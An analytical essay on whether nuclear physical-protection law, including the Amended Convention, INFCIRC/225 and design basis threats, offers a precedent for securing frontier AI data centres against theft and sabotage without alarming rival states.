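# Nuclear physical-protection rules as a precedent for securing AI facilities

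## Why protecting an AI site can alarm a rival

Physical protection is the nuclear industry's term for the guards, barriers, alarms, staff vetting and related measures that prevent theft and sabotage at a site or in transport. States accept a legal duty to provide it under the Amended Convention, a 1980 treaty that its members widened in 2005. A government that builds a better fence around a power reactor does not normally alarm its neighbours. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence now need to protect their sites too, but some of the measures open to them could greatly alarm a rival state. The nuclear rules are therefore of interest as a precedent, although few if any authors have proposed copying them in full.

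### What a frontier AI site holds

A frontier AI site is a data centre or laboratory where developers train, store or run the most capable AI models. A data centre looks like a plain warehouse from the outside and contains long rows of server racks with their power and cooling equipment. In an AI data centre, the racks hold graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that training can take a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, and that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city.

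Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists what a thief would find in such a data center: specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights. Some of the chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are small enough to smuggle.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a more valuable target because whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains their appeal largely by the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words of text. He also escapes the developer's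 monitoring and usage limits. The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out.

Research secrets are much easier to carry away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who took the right ideas could save years. An insight can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and nobody can confine it to one server because it is also in code, documents and researchers' memories.

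RAND sorted the attackers who might steal AI model weights into five grades, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. It built a matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers of the corresponding grade. It counted 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking a password, extortion, planting a job candidate, an armed break-in and a military takeover. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things, especially what the most capable attackers can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. States rarely mount operations of the top grade, but the victim of one may not find out for years.

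RAND's study covers only theft. Damaging a large cluster takes less skill than stealing from it, because disabling its cooling, transformers or generators is enough to stop it. States have also begun to attack data centres directly, as Iran did with drones in the Gulf in March 2026. Such attacks call for different defences, since vetting, restricted access and limiting knowledge of the whole design to a few people will hinder a spy but offer no protection against a missile.

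### The security dilemma

States cannot know one another's intentions, so a measure one state takes for its own safety can look to another like preparation to gain an advantage. The other responds in kind, and both may end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer calculated that a British line to Seistan would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage, while a Russian line there would give Russia a considerable offensive one.

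Even fortifications, which cannot move or invade, have failed to reassure rivals. Germany argued in 1932 that France's forts were offensive. The complaint was probably self-serving, but not absurd. Four years later, by Winston Churchill's account, the German foreign minister looked forward to Central European countries feeling very differently about their foreign policies once Germany's own western defences could keep France out. Fortifying its western frontier gave Germany more freedom to act in Central Europe.

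Jervis identified two conditions that weaken the security dilemma. The first is that defence has the advantage over attack. The second is that defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, which lets a state show its peaceful aims by what it builds. Negotiating a standard for guarding AI sites would be an attempt to create that visible difference.

### Breakout and hardening

A rival fears that a protected AI site could hide a breakout, a push to a decisive capability before anyone else can respond. The term has a fairly exact meaning in nuclear policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses it for producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts estimate how long this would take from a country's enrichment capacity (the number and quality of its centrifuges, which concentrate the isotope uranium-235) and the size and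 concentration of its uranium stock. The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept the breakout time at a year or more. By March 2022, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had exceeded its limits, an American official estimated the time at as little as one week.

The one-year figure was always a rough guide. By American estimates from 2022 and 2023, building a device would have taken several months to a year more. The figure was also calculated on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, so it left out any secret ones.

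In AI, breakout means rapidly building a system capable enough to give its owner dominance over everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) borrows the phrase "breakout times" and suggests that states could lengthen them by dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as the signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 scrapped ships. But AI has no agreed measure equivalent to a kilogram of enriched uranium. Computing power is perhaps the closest, but the research advances that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe keep changing how much a given capability requires.

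Being close to having a nuclear weapon can itself put a state in danger. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, Iran tried to benefit from its near-bomb capability during the regional war of 2023 to 2025, but the programme ended up undermining Iranian security.

Hardening means making a site able to survive military attack, for example by burial, air defence or dispersal. The current nuclear example is again in Iran, at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex just south of the Natanz enrichment site. American aircraft bombed Natanz in 2025. Officials described Pickaxe Mountain as a larger and better protected replacement for a damaged facility, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimates that parts of the complex may lie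 80 to 100 metres down. Gambrell (2026) notes in *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* that this might put the contents beyond the reach of even the most powerful American bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have never been inside.

Outsiders therefore have to guess what is happening at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear site in Iran. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank that follows the site by satellite, found raised and hardened tunnel entrances in the summer of 2026. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* could neither support nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges in. Another CSIS analysis called the site "highly suspicious" but acknowledged that imagery alone could not settle its full purpose. *What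 Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked President Trump in July 2026 whether the centrifuges were there, he answered, "They may have, we don't have it on record." He added that the United States would hit the area "probably pretty soon".

The site's depth was only one cause of that threat, since the two countries were already at war and Washington had many other reasons for suspicion. It is still a fair example of how a buried site encourages rivals to assume the worst when outsiders can't see inside.

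The options for protecting a data centre are similar. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, anti-drone jamming and air defence systems, but warns that these are costly and may still fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. Rochefort (2026) reports in *Guerre en Iran*, for the French technology site Clubic, that the United Arab Emirates revised its plans for a giant AI data centre under the threat of Iranian strikes, and that designers will now treat it like a military base. The threat of strikes is enough to explain that decision, but a state racing for AI dominance would want much the same building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even rumours of such hardening would alarm rivals.

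### A fence and a mountain

A state might fence a power reactor and vet the staff without any foreign government objecting. If it then put a data centre under a mountain, several governments might object. Its officials could truthfully describe both projects as protection, so that description does little to show whether other governments have reason to object.

Protecting an AI site can alarm a rival more than protecting a nuclear reactor does, and part of the reason seems to be that it may take away options the rival relies on. A fence around a power reactor stops a thief or a small armed group but leaves the reactor about as exposed to a foreign air force as before. No rival relies on stealing from a power reactor, or on being able to bomb it, to keep itself safe, but a rival may rely on both at a frontier AI site.

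Spies are already stealing from AI projects in peacetime. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a race to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), points out that successful espionage may let America's adversaries keep pace with an American project. Security good enough to stop the spies would therefore leave those adversaries behind. The paper also argues that a state left behind would probably feel justified in attacking, because it could see the leader's deployment of superintelligence as a threat to its existence. Putting the data centre under a hundred metres of rock would make that attack much harder. A data centre protected against both theft and attack would leave a lagging rival with few ways to catch up with the leader or stop it.

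On this reasoning, a rival can become alarmed well before anyone starts digging. The highest security levels in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme include isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. A company might need the state's help with some of these. From abroad, they would look a lot like a secret weapons programme, even if the company was only worried about spies. It is less clear how much a rival would lose. *The Manhattan Trap* holds that perfect security is impossible and points out that the Manhattan Project itself leaked to the Soviet Union, so rivals may have less to fear from security against spies than from fortification against attack.

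Other features of these sites are ambiguous for more mundane reasons. Brookings notes that developers build dedicated power plants beside their data centres to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of planned new facilities in the United States are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. A remote site with its own electricity can also keep running through an attack on the grid, and an analyst with a satellite photograph cannot tell whether the developer's motive was mainly commercial or protective.

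### The question and three answers to it

A standard for legitimate protection of a frontier AI site would have to pass two separate tests. States would have to agree on it, and a state's compliance would have to convince rivals that it was guarding the site and not preparing a breakout. A standard might be clear about fences, vetting and depth of burial and still reassure nobody, because a state could comply with every line of it while racing ahead with AI development inside the site.

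Leaving AI sites weakly guarded is a poor way to avoid alarming rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are wary of hardening these sites, also warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Rival governments share an interest in keeping the weights of such systems away from those actors.

One answer is for states to owe each other a duty to secure their AI sites against theft and sabotage, as they do with nuclear material. No author appears to have made this case in full, so anyone making it would have to draw on nuclear law and technical work such as RAND's.

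Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects should remain vulnerable to sabotage, because the threat of it deters a bid for dominance. They call this deterrence regime mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They also want model weights kept from rogue actors, so they would object to a shared duty to protect AI sites far more over hardening the sites against sabotage than over locks and staff vetting.

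A sceptic of both can reply that the nuclear precedent does not carry over, because AI differs from nuclear material in ways that would make the standard unworkable. No single published source makes this whole argument either. The closest is AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which criticises MAIM rather than nuclear law. Its central problem applies to both, since states may be unable to see from outside how close a rival's project is to superintelligence.

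## How guarding nuclear material became an international duty

For the first two decades of civil nuclear power, governments treated the guards and locks at their plants as a domestic matter. Most now have a legal duty to one another to provide them. The change took about forty years, and states accepted the need to guard nuclear material more readily than they accepted outside influence over how to do it.

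### Advice that exporters turned into a condition of sale

The IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972 and reissued them in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, the name specialists still use. The recommendations were advice that governments had not promised to follow.

Exporters gave the advice some force. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The main exporting states, now known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, responded by agreeing common terms of sale, which they published in 1978. The terms required buyers to put the supplied material and plants under effective physical protection. The suppliers agreed the levels of protection among themselves, taking account of international recommendations, and each was to write them into its agreement with the buyer. Also in 1978, the United States Congress made adequate physical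 security a condition of American nuclear exports.

A country that wanted foreign fuel or reactors therefore had a commercial reason to guard them well. The arrangement put the least pressure on countries that could supply themselves, including most of those with nuclear weapons. It also left the guarding to the buyer's government, as every later text has done.

### A treaty about shipments

Diplomats drafted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in Vienna between 1977 and 1979. It opened for signature in March 1980 and entered into force in February 1987. The protection duties in the original text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2026), apply to nuclear material used for peaceful purposes while it is in transit between countries.

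The journey begins when the material leaves the shipper's site and ends when it reaches the receiver's. During the journey, each member must ensure, as far as practicable, that material on its territory or aboard its ships and aircraft has the protection set out in an annex. The annex sorts material into three categories by kind and quantity. When a shipment stops for storage, Category III, the least dangerous, needs only an area with controlled access. Category II needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a barrier with few entrances. Category I, which starts at two kilograms for plutonium, needs all of that, plus vetted staff and guards in close contact with a response force. Escorts must watch Category I material constantly while it is moving.

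Non-members must meet the Convention's standard if they want to trade nuclear material with members. A member may not export nuclear material without assurances that it will be protected at these levels in transit, and may not import any from a non-member without the same assurances. It also may not let a shipment between two non-members pass through its territory or ports without such assurances.

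The Convention required members to make the theft of nuclear material a crime and to help one another recover it, even when thieves took it from a domestic store. But its required levels of protection covered international shipments only until they reached the receiving facility, and it expressly preserved each state's sovereign rights over the material it used and stored at home. A government could keep plutonium in a poorly secured building without breaking the Convention, as long as it never sent the plutonium abroad.

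This limit probably reflects which countries were obviously at risk. The countries a shipment crosses have a clear interest in how well its owner guards it. A domestic store can seem to concern only its owner until someone steals material from it and takes it across a border.

### Sovereignty and the talks of 1999 to 2005

In 1999 some states told the IAEA that the Convention was incomplete. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), the Director General's account of what followed, describes six years of meetings. An expert group concluded in May 2001 that the international regime clearly needed strengthening. On 9 September 2001, two days before the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the Director General convened a second group to draft an amendment.

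Not everyone had wanted an amendment. France admitted as much in a candid statement to the 2005 treaty conference, which appears with the summary records in the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006). At first, the French delegation recalled, the old Convention and the IAEA recommendations had seemed sufficient. The terrorist threat changed that, but it did not make states willing to accept outside scrutiny. Between 1999 and 2001 the first expert group recommended keeping several things out of any amendment:

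- coverage of military nuclear material and activities
- regular reports by members on how they were carrying out the Convention
- peer review, in which foreign experts assess a state's protection
- any rule making INFCIRC/225 legally binding.

France gave three reasons for these omissions: states bore the primary responsibility for protection, their measures were highly sensitive and confidential, and some states, including France, had military nuclear programmes. It added that states could consider such provisions for nuclear safety but not for nuclear security. The distinction makes sense because a report on how a reactor's operators prevent theft might be very useful to a thief, unlike a report on how they prevent accidents.

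The drafting group met six times between December 2001 and March 2003. By France's account, it agreed on over 90 percent of the draft, but disputes over the rest delayed a conference. Austria and 24 other states then proposed a compromise text, and China added a clause to meet the most serious objections. Delegations from 88 member states and Euratom, the European nuclear body, met in Vienna from 4 to 8 July 2005. The conference adopted the Amendment by consensus on the morning of 8 July, the day after bombers killed 52 people in London.

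### What the Amended Convention requires

Article 2A, the central provision, obliges each member to establish and maintain "an appropriate physical protection regime" for the peaceful nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* gives the regime four aims. It must protect material against theft during use, storage and transport, and allow the state to locate missing material rapidly and recover it where appropriate. It must also protect material and facilities against sabotage, and limit the radiological consequences if sabotage occurs.

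The Convention defines sabotage narrowly, as a deliberate act that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. It likewise covers a facility only if damage to it could release a significant amount of radiation or radioactive material. The treaty protects the public from such a release, but it does not protect the owner's interest in keeping the plant running.

To meet the four aims, each member must pass the necessary laws, name an authority to enforce them and take any other measures needed. It must also apply twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L, "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

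Principles A to E assign responsibility for protection. Each government is entirely responsible for protection within its country, and during international transport a state remains responsible until it properly transfers that responsibility to another state. The government must have a system of licensing and inspection, with sanctions it can enforce. It uses its own inspectors, since the Convention does not provide for any others. The authority that regulates protection should be independent of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Licence holders, such as the company that runs a reactor or ships its fuel, should have prime responsibility for carrying out the measures.

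Three more principles concern how a state designs its protection. It should base the design on a current evaluation of the threat (G). It should use a graded approach, with stronger protection where the material is more attractive to thieves or where theft or sabotage would do more harm (H). And it should build in defence in depth, so that an intruder has to get past several different kinds of protection, such as a wall, an alarm and a vetting system (I).

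The remaining four are about keeping the system working. Every organisation involved should give due priority to security culture, which roughly means that staff take the rules seriously (F). A quality assurance programme should give confidence that the measures meet their requirements (J). Licence holders and authorities should prepare and practise plans for responding to theft and sabotage (K). The state should keep confidential any information that would help an attacker (L).

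These rules do not specify how many guards a plant needs or how thick its walls should be. The annex's three levels still apply only to international transport. For domestic storage, the preamble only mentions international recommendations that can provide guidance. A member may also exempt material that it reasonably decides does not need such a regime, as long as it manages that material prudently.

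At the conference Argentina tried to loosen the twelve principles further, arguing that a principle is not a rule of law and that states should only have to "have regard" to them. Canada would have preferred to tighten them by deleting the qualifying words about what is reasonable and practicable. Six delegations, including Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom, supported Canada's comment, and the text stayed as it was. Japan wanted to move the principles to an annex, but gave way when the chairman explained that the experts had deliberately put them in the body of the treaty.

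The criminal provisions are firmer. The 1980 text already required members to punish theft, robbery and embezzlement of nuclear material, threats to use it to cause serious harm, and unauthorised use likely to hurt someone. The Amendment adds smuggling nuclear material across a border and sabotaging a nuclear facility. It also covers people who organise these offences or knowingly contribute to a group that commits them. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, and it may no longer refuse extradition solely because the crime was political. It may still refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is a pretext for persecuting him, for example over his religion or political opinions.

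The duties to cooperate vary in strength. After a theft, a member must take appropriate steps to inform the states that appear to be concerned as soon as possible, and must give any state that asks as much help as is feasible in recovering the material. If it learns of a credible threat to sabotage a plant in another country, it must "decide on appropriate steps" to warn that country, which leaves it some room to protect its intelligence sources. If saboteurs strike one of its own plants, it must take steps to inform the states that radiation is likely to reach. A state asked for help after sabotage need only decide promptly whether it can give any.

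Members are to consult one another, as appropriate, about the design of protection systems for international transport, but they only "may" do so for their domestic plants. Under Article 6, no member has to share information if its own law forbids it or if sharing it would endanger its security or the protection of its plants. A state can therefore comply fully while telling other members very little about what its guards do.

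### What the Amended Convention leaves out

Article 2(5) excludes nuclear material that a state uses or retains for military purposes, and any facility containing such material. On its face, this puts a plant that holds both civilian and military material entirely outside the Convention. The text provides no procedure for anyone else to question how a state has classified its material. On the protection of military material, the preamble contains only an understanding that it receives, and will continue to receive, stringent protection.

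No delegation commented on this exclusion when the chairman reached the paragraph, and he sent it on to the drafting committee. The experts had settled the matter years earlier. Judging by France's statement, the likely reason for the exclusion was that states with military programmes would not open them to an international rule. An amendment that tried to cover those programmes would probably have lost the members whose plants mattered most.

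Delegates spent far longer on Article 2(4)(b), which excludes two kinds of military activity from the Convention. The first is what armed forces do during an armed conflict, where the laws of war apply. The second is what a state's military forces do in the exercise of their official duties, "inasmuch as" other rules of international law govern those activities.

Mexico objected to the second part throughout the talks. It feared that the Convention would not cover a soldier who sabotaged a foreign reactor in peacetime, and that members could not use it to seek his extradition. Cuba, Brazil, Colombia and Pakistan shared some or all of this concern. Much of the dispute was over the phrase "inasmuch as". It can mean "to the extent that", which would leave the Convention covering whatever other law does not, or "because", which would take all official military activity out of the Convention.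 Mexico proposed "insofar as" to remove the ambiguity. The United States and the United Kingdom replied that this would change the substance, and Mexico eventually accepted the English wording on the understanding that it would follow the Spanish version.

Supporters of the clause had copied it from existing treaties against terrorism. The American representative said that many delegations had come to make sabotage a crime, not to discuss whether the treaty should apply to soldiers. Argentina then suggested at least defining "military forces", again in words borrowed from those treaties, and the proposal won broad support. Russia could not accept the definition because it did not fit Russian law, which gave the armed forces a role in physical protection. The chairman explained that Interior Ministry troops, not the regular military, guarded Russia's nuclear sites. The United States pointed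 out that a text Russia could not ratify would help nobody, and the conference left the definition out.

Agreement depended on including China's clause, Article 2(4)(c), under which nothing in the Convention counts as lawful authorisation to use or threaten force against peaceful nuclear material or facilities. Russia credited the clause with making the deal possible.

The clause only prevents a state from citing the Convention as permission for an attack; it does not forbid one. Mexico proposed a preamble stating that acts against nuclear facilities in peacetime are contrary to international law. Australia objected that this went far beyond existing law. Canada and the United States noted that the relevant article of the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol names only nuclear power stations, and the United States added that even the protection of those stations is not absolute.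 Mexico settled for a quotation from the United Nations Charter, in which members promise to refrain from using force against one another.

Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and two delegations alluded to the attack during the debate. Israel sat on the drafting committee and joined the consensus, though it might well have found a real prohibition harder to accept.

### Resolution 1540 and the wait for ratifications

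While the Amendment was still in draft, the Security Council created a separate duty by a much quicker route. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to develop and maintain "appropriate effective physical protection measures" for materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, so the resolution binds all UN members, whether or not they have joined the Convention. Unlike the Convention, it does not exempt military material.

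The resolution's weakness is its vagueness. The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", and the committee it set up to follow progress relies mainly on what governments choose to report. Some states also disliked the method, including Pakistan, which voted in favour as a Council member but questioned whether fifteen governments should legislate for the rest of the world. At the 2005 conference, the United Kingdom said on behalf of the European Union that the amended Convention would meet the obligations in Resolution 1540.

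The Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force. Under the original Convention, two thirds of the parties had to ratify a change before it could bind any of them. The Convention had 112 parties in July 2005, including Euratom, so 75 ratifications would have been enough at that point. But states kept joining the Convention without ratifying the Amendment, which raised the threshold to 102 by 2016.

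Domestic politics slowed ratification further, even in countries that strongly supported the Amendment. The United States had sponsored the text, and its Senate approved ratification in 2008, but Congress did not pass the criminal laws needed to carry it out until 2015. Nothing about the delay suggests that the United States doubted how well other countries guarded their nuclear material.

President Obama tried to speed matters up with a series of Nuclear Security Summits in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Around fifty governments attended. The communiqués were not binding, but leaders brought individual pledges, such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium or ratifying the Amendment. At The Hague, 35 states promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's recommendations, which brought those recommendations closer to being binding than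 the treaty had. The summits also showed how much nuclear security depended on relations between the great powers. Russia, which has more nuclear material than any other country, stayed away from the 2016 summit after its break with the West over Crimea.

At the close of the 2005 conference, its president, Alec Baer, urged delegates to act quickly and said the London bombings were a more effective argument for doing so than any they could have imagined. The Amendment did not enter into force until 8 May 2016, a month after Nicaragua supplied the last ratification needed.

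### The review conferences and who is bound

The Amended Convention calls for conferences to review whether the treaty is still adequate. The first met in Vienna in the spring of 2022, a year late because of the pandemic and weeks after Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Many delegations condemned the seizure, but the members agreed that the treaty remained adequate and did not reopen the text. The second conference will take place in Vienna in April 2027, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

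Membership is still growing, but slowly. By mid-2025 the original Convention had around 165 parties and the Amendment close to 140. In the year to June 2025, Liberia joined both and Mongolia ratified the Amendment. The Amendment binds only states that ratify it, so more than twenty parties to the original Convention have no duty under the Amendment to protect nuclear material at home, although Resolution 1540 applies to them.

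Most of these holdouts do not seem to be resisting on principle. Small states with little or no nuclear industry have few lawyers to spare for such a treaty and little reason to hurry. That year the IAEA ran workshops from Havana to Dar es Salaam, met parliamentarians from the Gambia and Zambia to learn what was delaying their countries, and helped thirteen governments draft nuclear security laws.

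Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, including several pairs of bitter rivals, have ratified the Amendment: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and Israel. North Korea has joined neither the Amendment nor the original Convention. The treaty covers less material than this list might suggest. By most estimates, over 80 percent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material lies outside civilian programmes, and Article 2(5) leaves the military part of it to the states that own it.

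### Has any state objected to another's guards?

The case for using nuclear law as a precedent depends on the claim that states do not see physical protection as a threat. The 2005 negotiating record is a fair test of this claim, because rival states negotiated for five days and argued over single words. Baer opened the conference by saying that physical protection as a goal in itself "was not controversial", and nobody contradicted him. In the summary records, no delegation complains that another state guards its nuclear plants too heavily or suspects that the guards serve another purpose.

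The dispute over Russia's troops is the most telling example. Delegates spent parts of two days discussing whether the uniformed forces that surrounded Russia's nuclear sites counted as military under the treaty, but nobody suggested that the forces should not be there.

States did refuse to accept reporting duties and foreign reviewers. Pakistan joined the consensus on the understanding that each state alone was responsible for its own protection regime, and that stronger protection would not unduly restrict peaceful nuclear trade. Paraguay wanted to extend the treaty to all radioactive material, but withdrew the idea after other states objected to its scale. The American delegate said his country's regulator would not want to organise protection for every dental surgery.

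States also disagreed about shipping. A draft clause protected rights of navigation, and Argentina complained that it served only the states that shipped nuclear material, not the coastal states whose waters might suffer. After a day of failed attempts to reword the clause, the chairman proposed deleting it and everyone agreed. Coastal states had raised similar worries in 1992, when Japan brought plutonium home from France, escorted by an armed coast guard ship, and several governments asked Japan to keep the shipment out of their waters. They mainly feared an accident with the cargo.

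The strongest worry in Vienna, shared by Cuba, Mexico and others, was that the treaty might leave nuclear plants too exposed to attack by foreign armies. Nobody argued that guarding the plants would make them too safe, but a rival may fear that guarding a frontier AI site would do so.

The silence in the record is evidence, but it has limits. Most of those present belonged to a treaty meant to promote physical protection, so they were unlikely to include its fiercest critics. Iran attended only as an observer. The delegates were also discussing protection against thieves and terrorists rather than hardening. Most importantly, the experts had excluded military sites from consideration years before, so a delegation alarmed by a rival's weapons stores had no occasion to say so.

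Outside that setting, governments have objected to measures that another state described as protection. In 2009 Iran disclosed that it was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and said it had chosen the site because of threats of military attack. The American, British and French leaders publicly denounced the project for its secrecy, and President Obama added that the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme. It is hard to tell whether they also objected to the underground site itself, but Iran's explanation did not reassure them.

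At Zaporizhzhia, Russia has presented its forces as protecting the plant, while Ukraine regards them as occupiers. The Convention offers Russia little support, because it makes each state responsible for protection within its own territory. States have accepted guards who answer to the plant's own government and are there to stop criminals, not just any force that protects a plant.

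## How the nuclear rules define the attacker

The Amended Convention requires each member to have an "appropriate" protection regime but does not specify how strong it should be. For that, most governments turn to the IAEA recommendations, INFCIRC/225. The current version, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), is the fifth revision. It sorts nuclear material by the harm a thief could do with it and sets rules for guarding each category. Under it, each state should also describe the attackers its plants must be able to defeat. These descriptions normally exclude foreign armies, which may be much of the reason one state's nuclear guards so rarely alarm another state.

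The recommendations are not legally binding by themselves, but some laws and agreements refer to them. Under an American export regulation (reproduced by FindLaw), countries that receive nuclear exports must provide protection at least comparable to what Revision 5 recommends. Lackner notes in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* that some agreements commit the parties to follow all future revisions, while others cite a particular one. Many national regulators say they follow the spirit of the text but not every word.

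### Grading the material

To apply the graded approach to theft, the recommendations sort fresh material into three categories by type and quantity.

| Fresh material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
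| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | none | 10 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

The uranium-235 figures count only that isotope, so 5 kg of it at 20 percent enrichment means 25 kg of uranium. The Category I thresholds are well below the amount a bomb-maker would probably want. Under safeguards, the IAEA's separate system for checking that states do not divert material, inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb. A thief would have to empty five stores holding just under 2 kg each to get that much.

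Used reactor fuel is dangerous to steal because it is intensely radioactive. The recommendations therefore let a state lower the category of some used fuel by one step while the dose rate a metre away exceeds one gray an hour. At that rate, a thief a metre away would take about four hours to receive a dose that kills roughly half of untreated people. This is not much of an obstacle to someone willing to die, and the recommendations advise states that expect such attackers to think carefully before lowering the category. Concern about the idea that used fuel is self-protecting helped prompt the fifth revision of the recommendations, according to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile* (2024), its plan for the sixth.

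The categories determine where an operator may keep the material. Category III material needs at least a limited access area, where the operator controls who comes in. Category II material belongs in a protected area inside the limited access area, with a physical barrier, intrusion alarms and few entrances. Guards there search people and vehicles, and staff watch the alarms day and night from a central station. Anyone whose trustworthiness the authorities have not checked needs an escort.

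Category I material belongs in an inner area within the protected area, ideally with only one entrance. Private vehicles may not enter, and guards search people for material on their way out. Nobody should work there unobserved, so many operators require at least two people to be present. When not in use, the material goes into a locked, alarmed strong room.

Theft categories are a poor guide to the danger of sabotage. Fresh fuel for a typical power reactor is enriched to less than 5 percent, so it never rises above Category III, but damage to the reactor could spread radiation over a wide area. Each state therefore also decides which radiological consequences are unacceptable and which are severe enough to justify the strictest protection. At plants where sabotage could have consequences that severe, the operator identifies vital areas, such as rooms with essential cooling equipment, and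 gives them extra barriers and access controls inside the protected area.

### Writing the design basis threat

An operator needs to know both what to guard and whom to guard it against. A door that would keep out a burglar with a crowbar might not delay a team with explosives for even a minute. The design basis threat is the written description of the attackers that a site's protection must defeat, including their numbers, tools and insider help. The concept entered INFCIRC/225 with the fourth revision in 1999, according to the IAEA (2016).

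The IAEA's guide to defining the attacker starts with a national threat assessment. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, the nuclear regulator and other bodies pool what they know about people who might attack nuclear sites. They record the likely size of a group, its weapons, explosives, vehicles and money, its computer skills, and whether its members would risk their lives. They should also consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated.

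One agency then turns the assessment into a design basis threat in five steps:

1. Officials remove adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm, or who seem to have neither the motive nor the intention to try. They should not remove an adversary merely because the existing guards could defeat it. An operator might later cut those guards if the design basis threat no longer called for them.
2. They group the remaining adversaries into types. Each type has to be a realistic combination of traits, so officials should not just combine the most extreme abilities of every group.
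3. They adjust the result for policy reasons. Gaps in the intelligence usually lead them to assume a more capable attacker, while the cost of protection may push the other way.
4. They tailor it to particular sites, taking account of location, design and local threats.
5. They consult the other authorities and affected parties, and then the agency in charge settles the text.

Because of the third step, the finished document partly reflects a political decision about how much protection to pay for. Officials may compare a nuclear plant with a chemical plant that could cause similar harm. They may also consider whether neighbouring states trust the country's nuclear security.

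Few people see the full text of a design basis threat. The regulator sends it to the operators concerned, who use it to work out specific attack scenarios and design protection against them. They may also have to submit a security plan for approval. For less dangerous material, the regulator may keep the threat information to itself and tell operators which measures to install. The IAEA advises everyone who holds a design basis threat to protect it as sensitive information, since an attacker could learn from it how large a force the guards expect. The United States publishes an outline that mentions vehicle bombs and well-trained attackers who are willing to die, but keeps the details secret. A foreign government can therefore know that a plant has guards without knowing what kind of attack they could defeat.

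### Attackers that operators need not defeat

A national threat assessment will include some adversaries that are too strong for any power company to defend against. The IAEA recommends that the state choose a level of attacker capability, take the main responsibility for attackers above it, and write the design basis threat for those below it. The operator may still help against stronger attackers, for example by limiting the damage. Officials are supposed to balance cost, the effect on operations and other considerations when choosing the level, so it can differ between countries.

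The guide lists terrorists, other criminals and extremists as examples of potential adversaries. It does not list foreign armed forces, although it tells states to consider attacks from a distance with drones or missiles.

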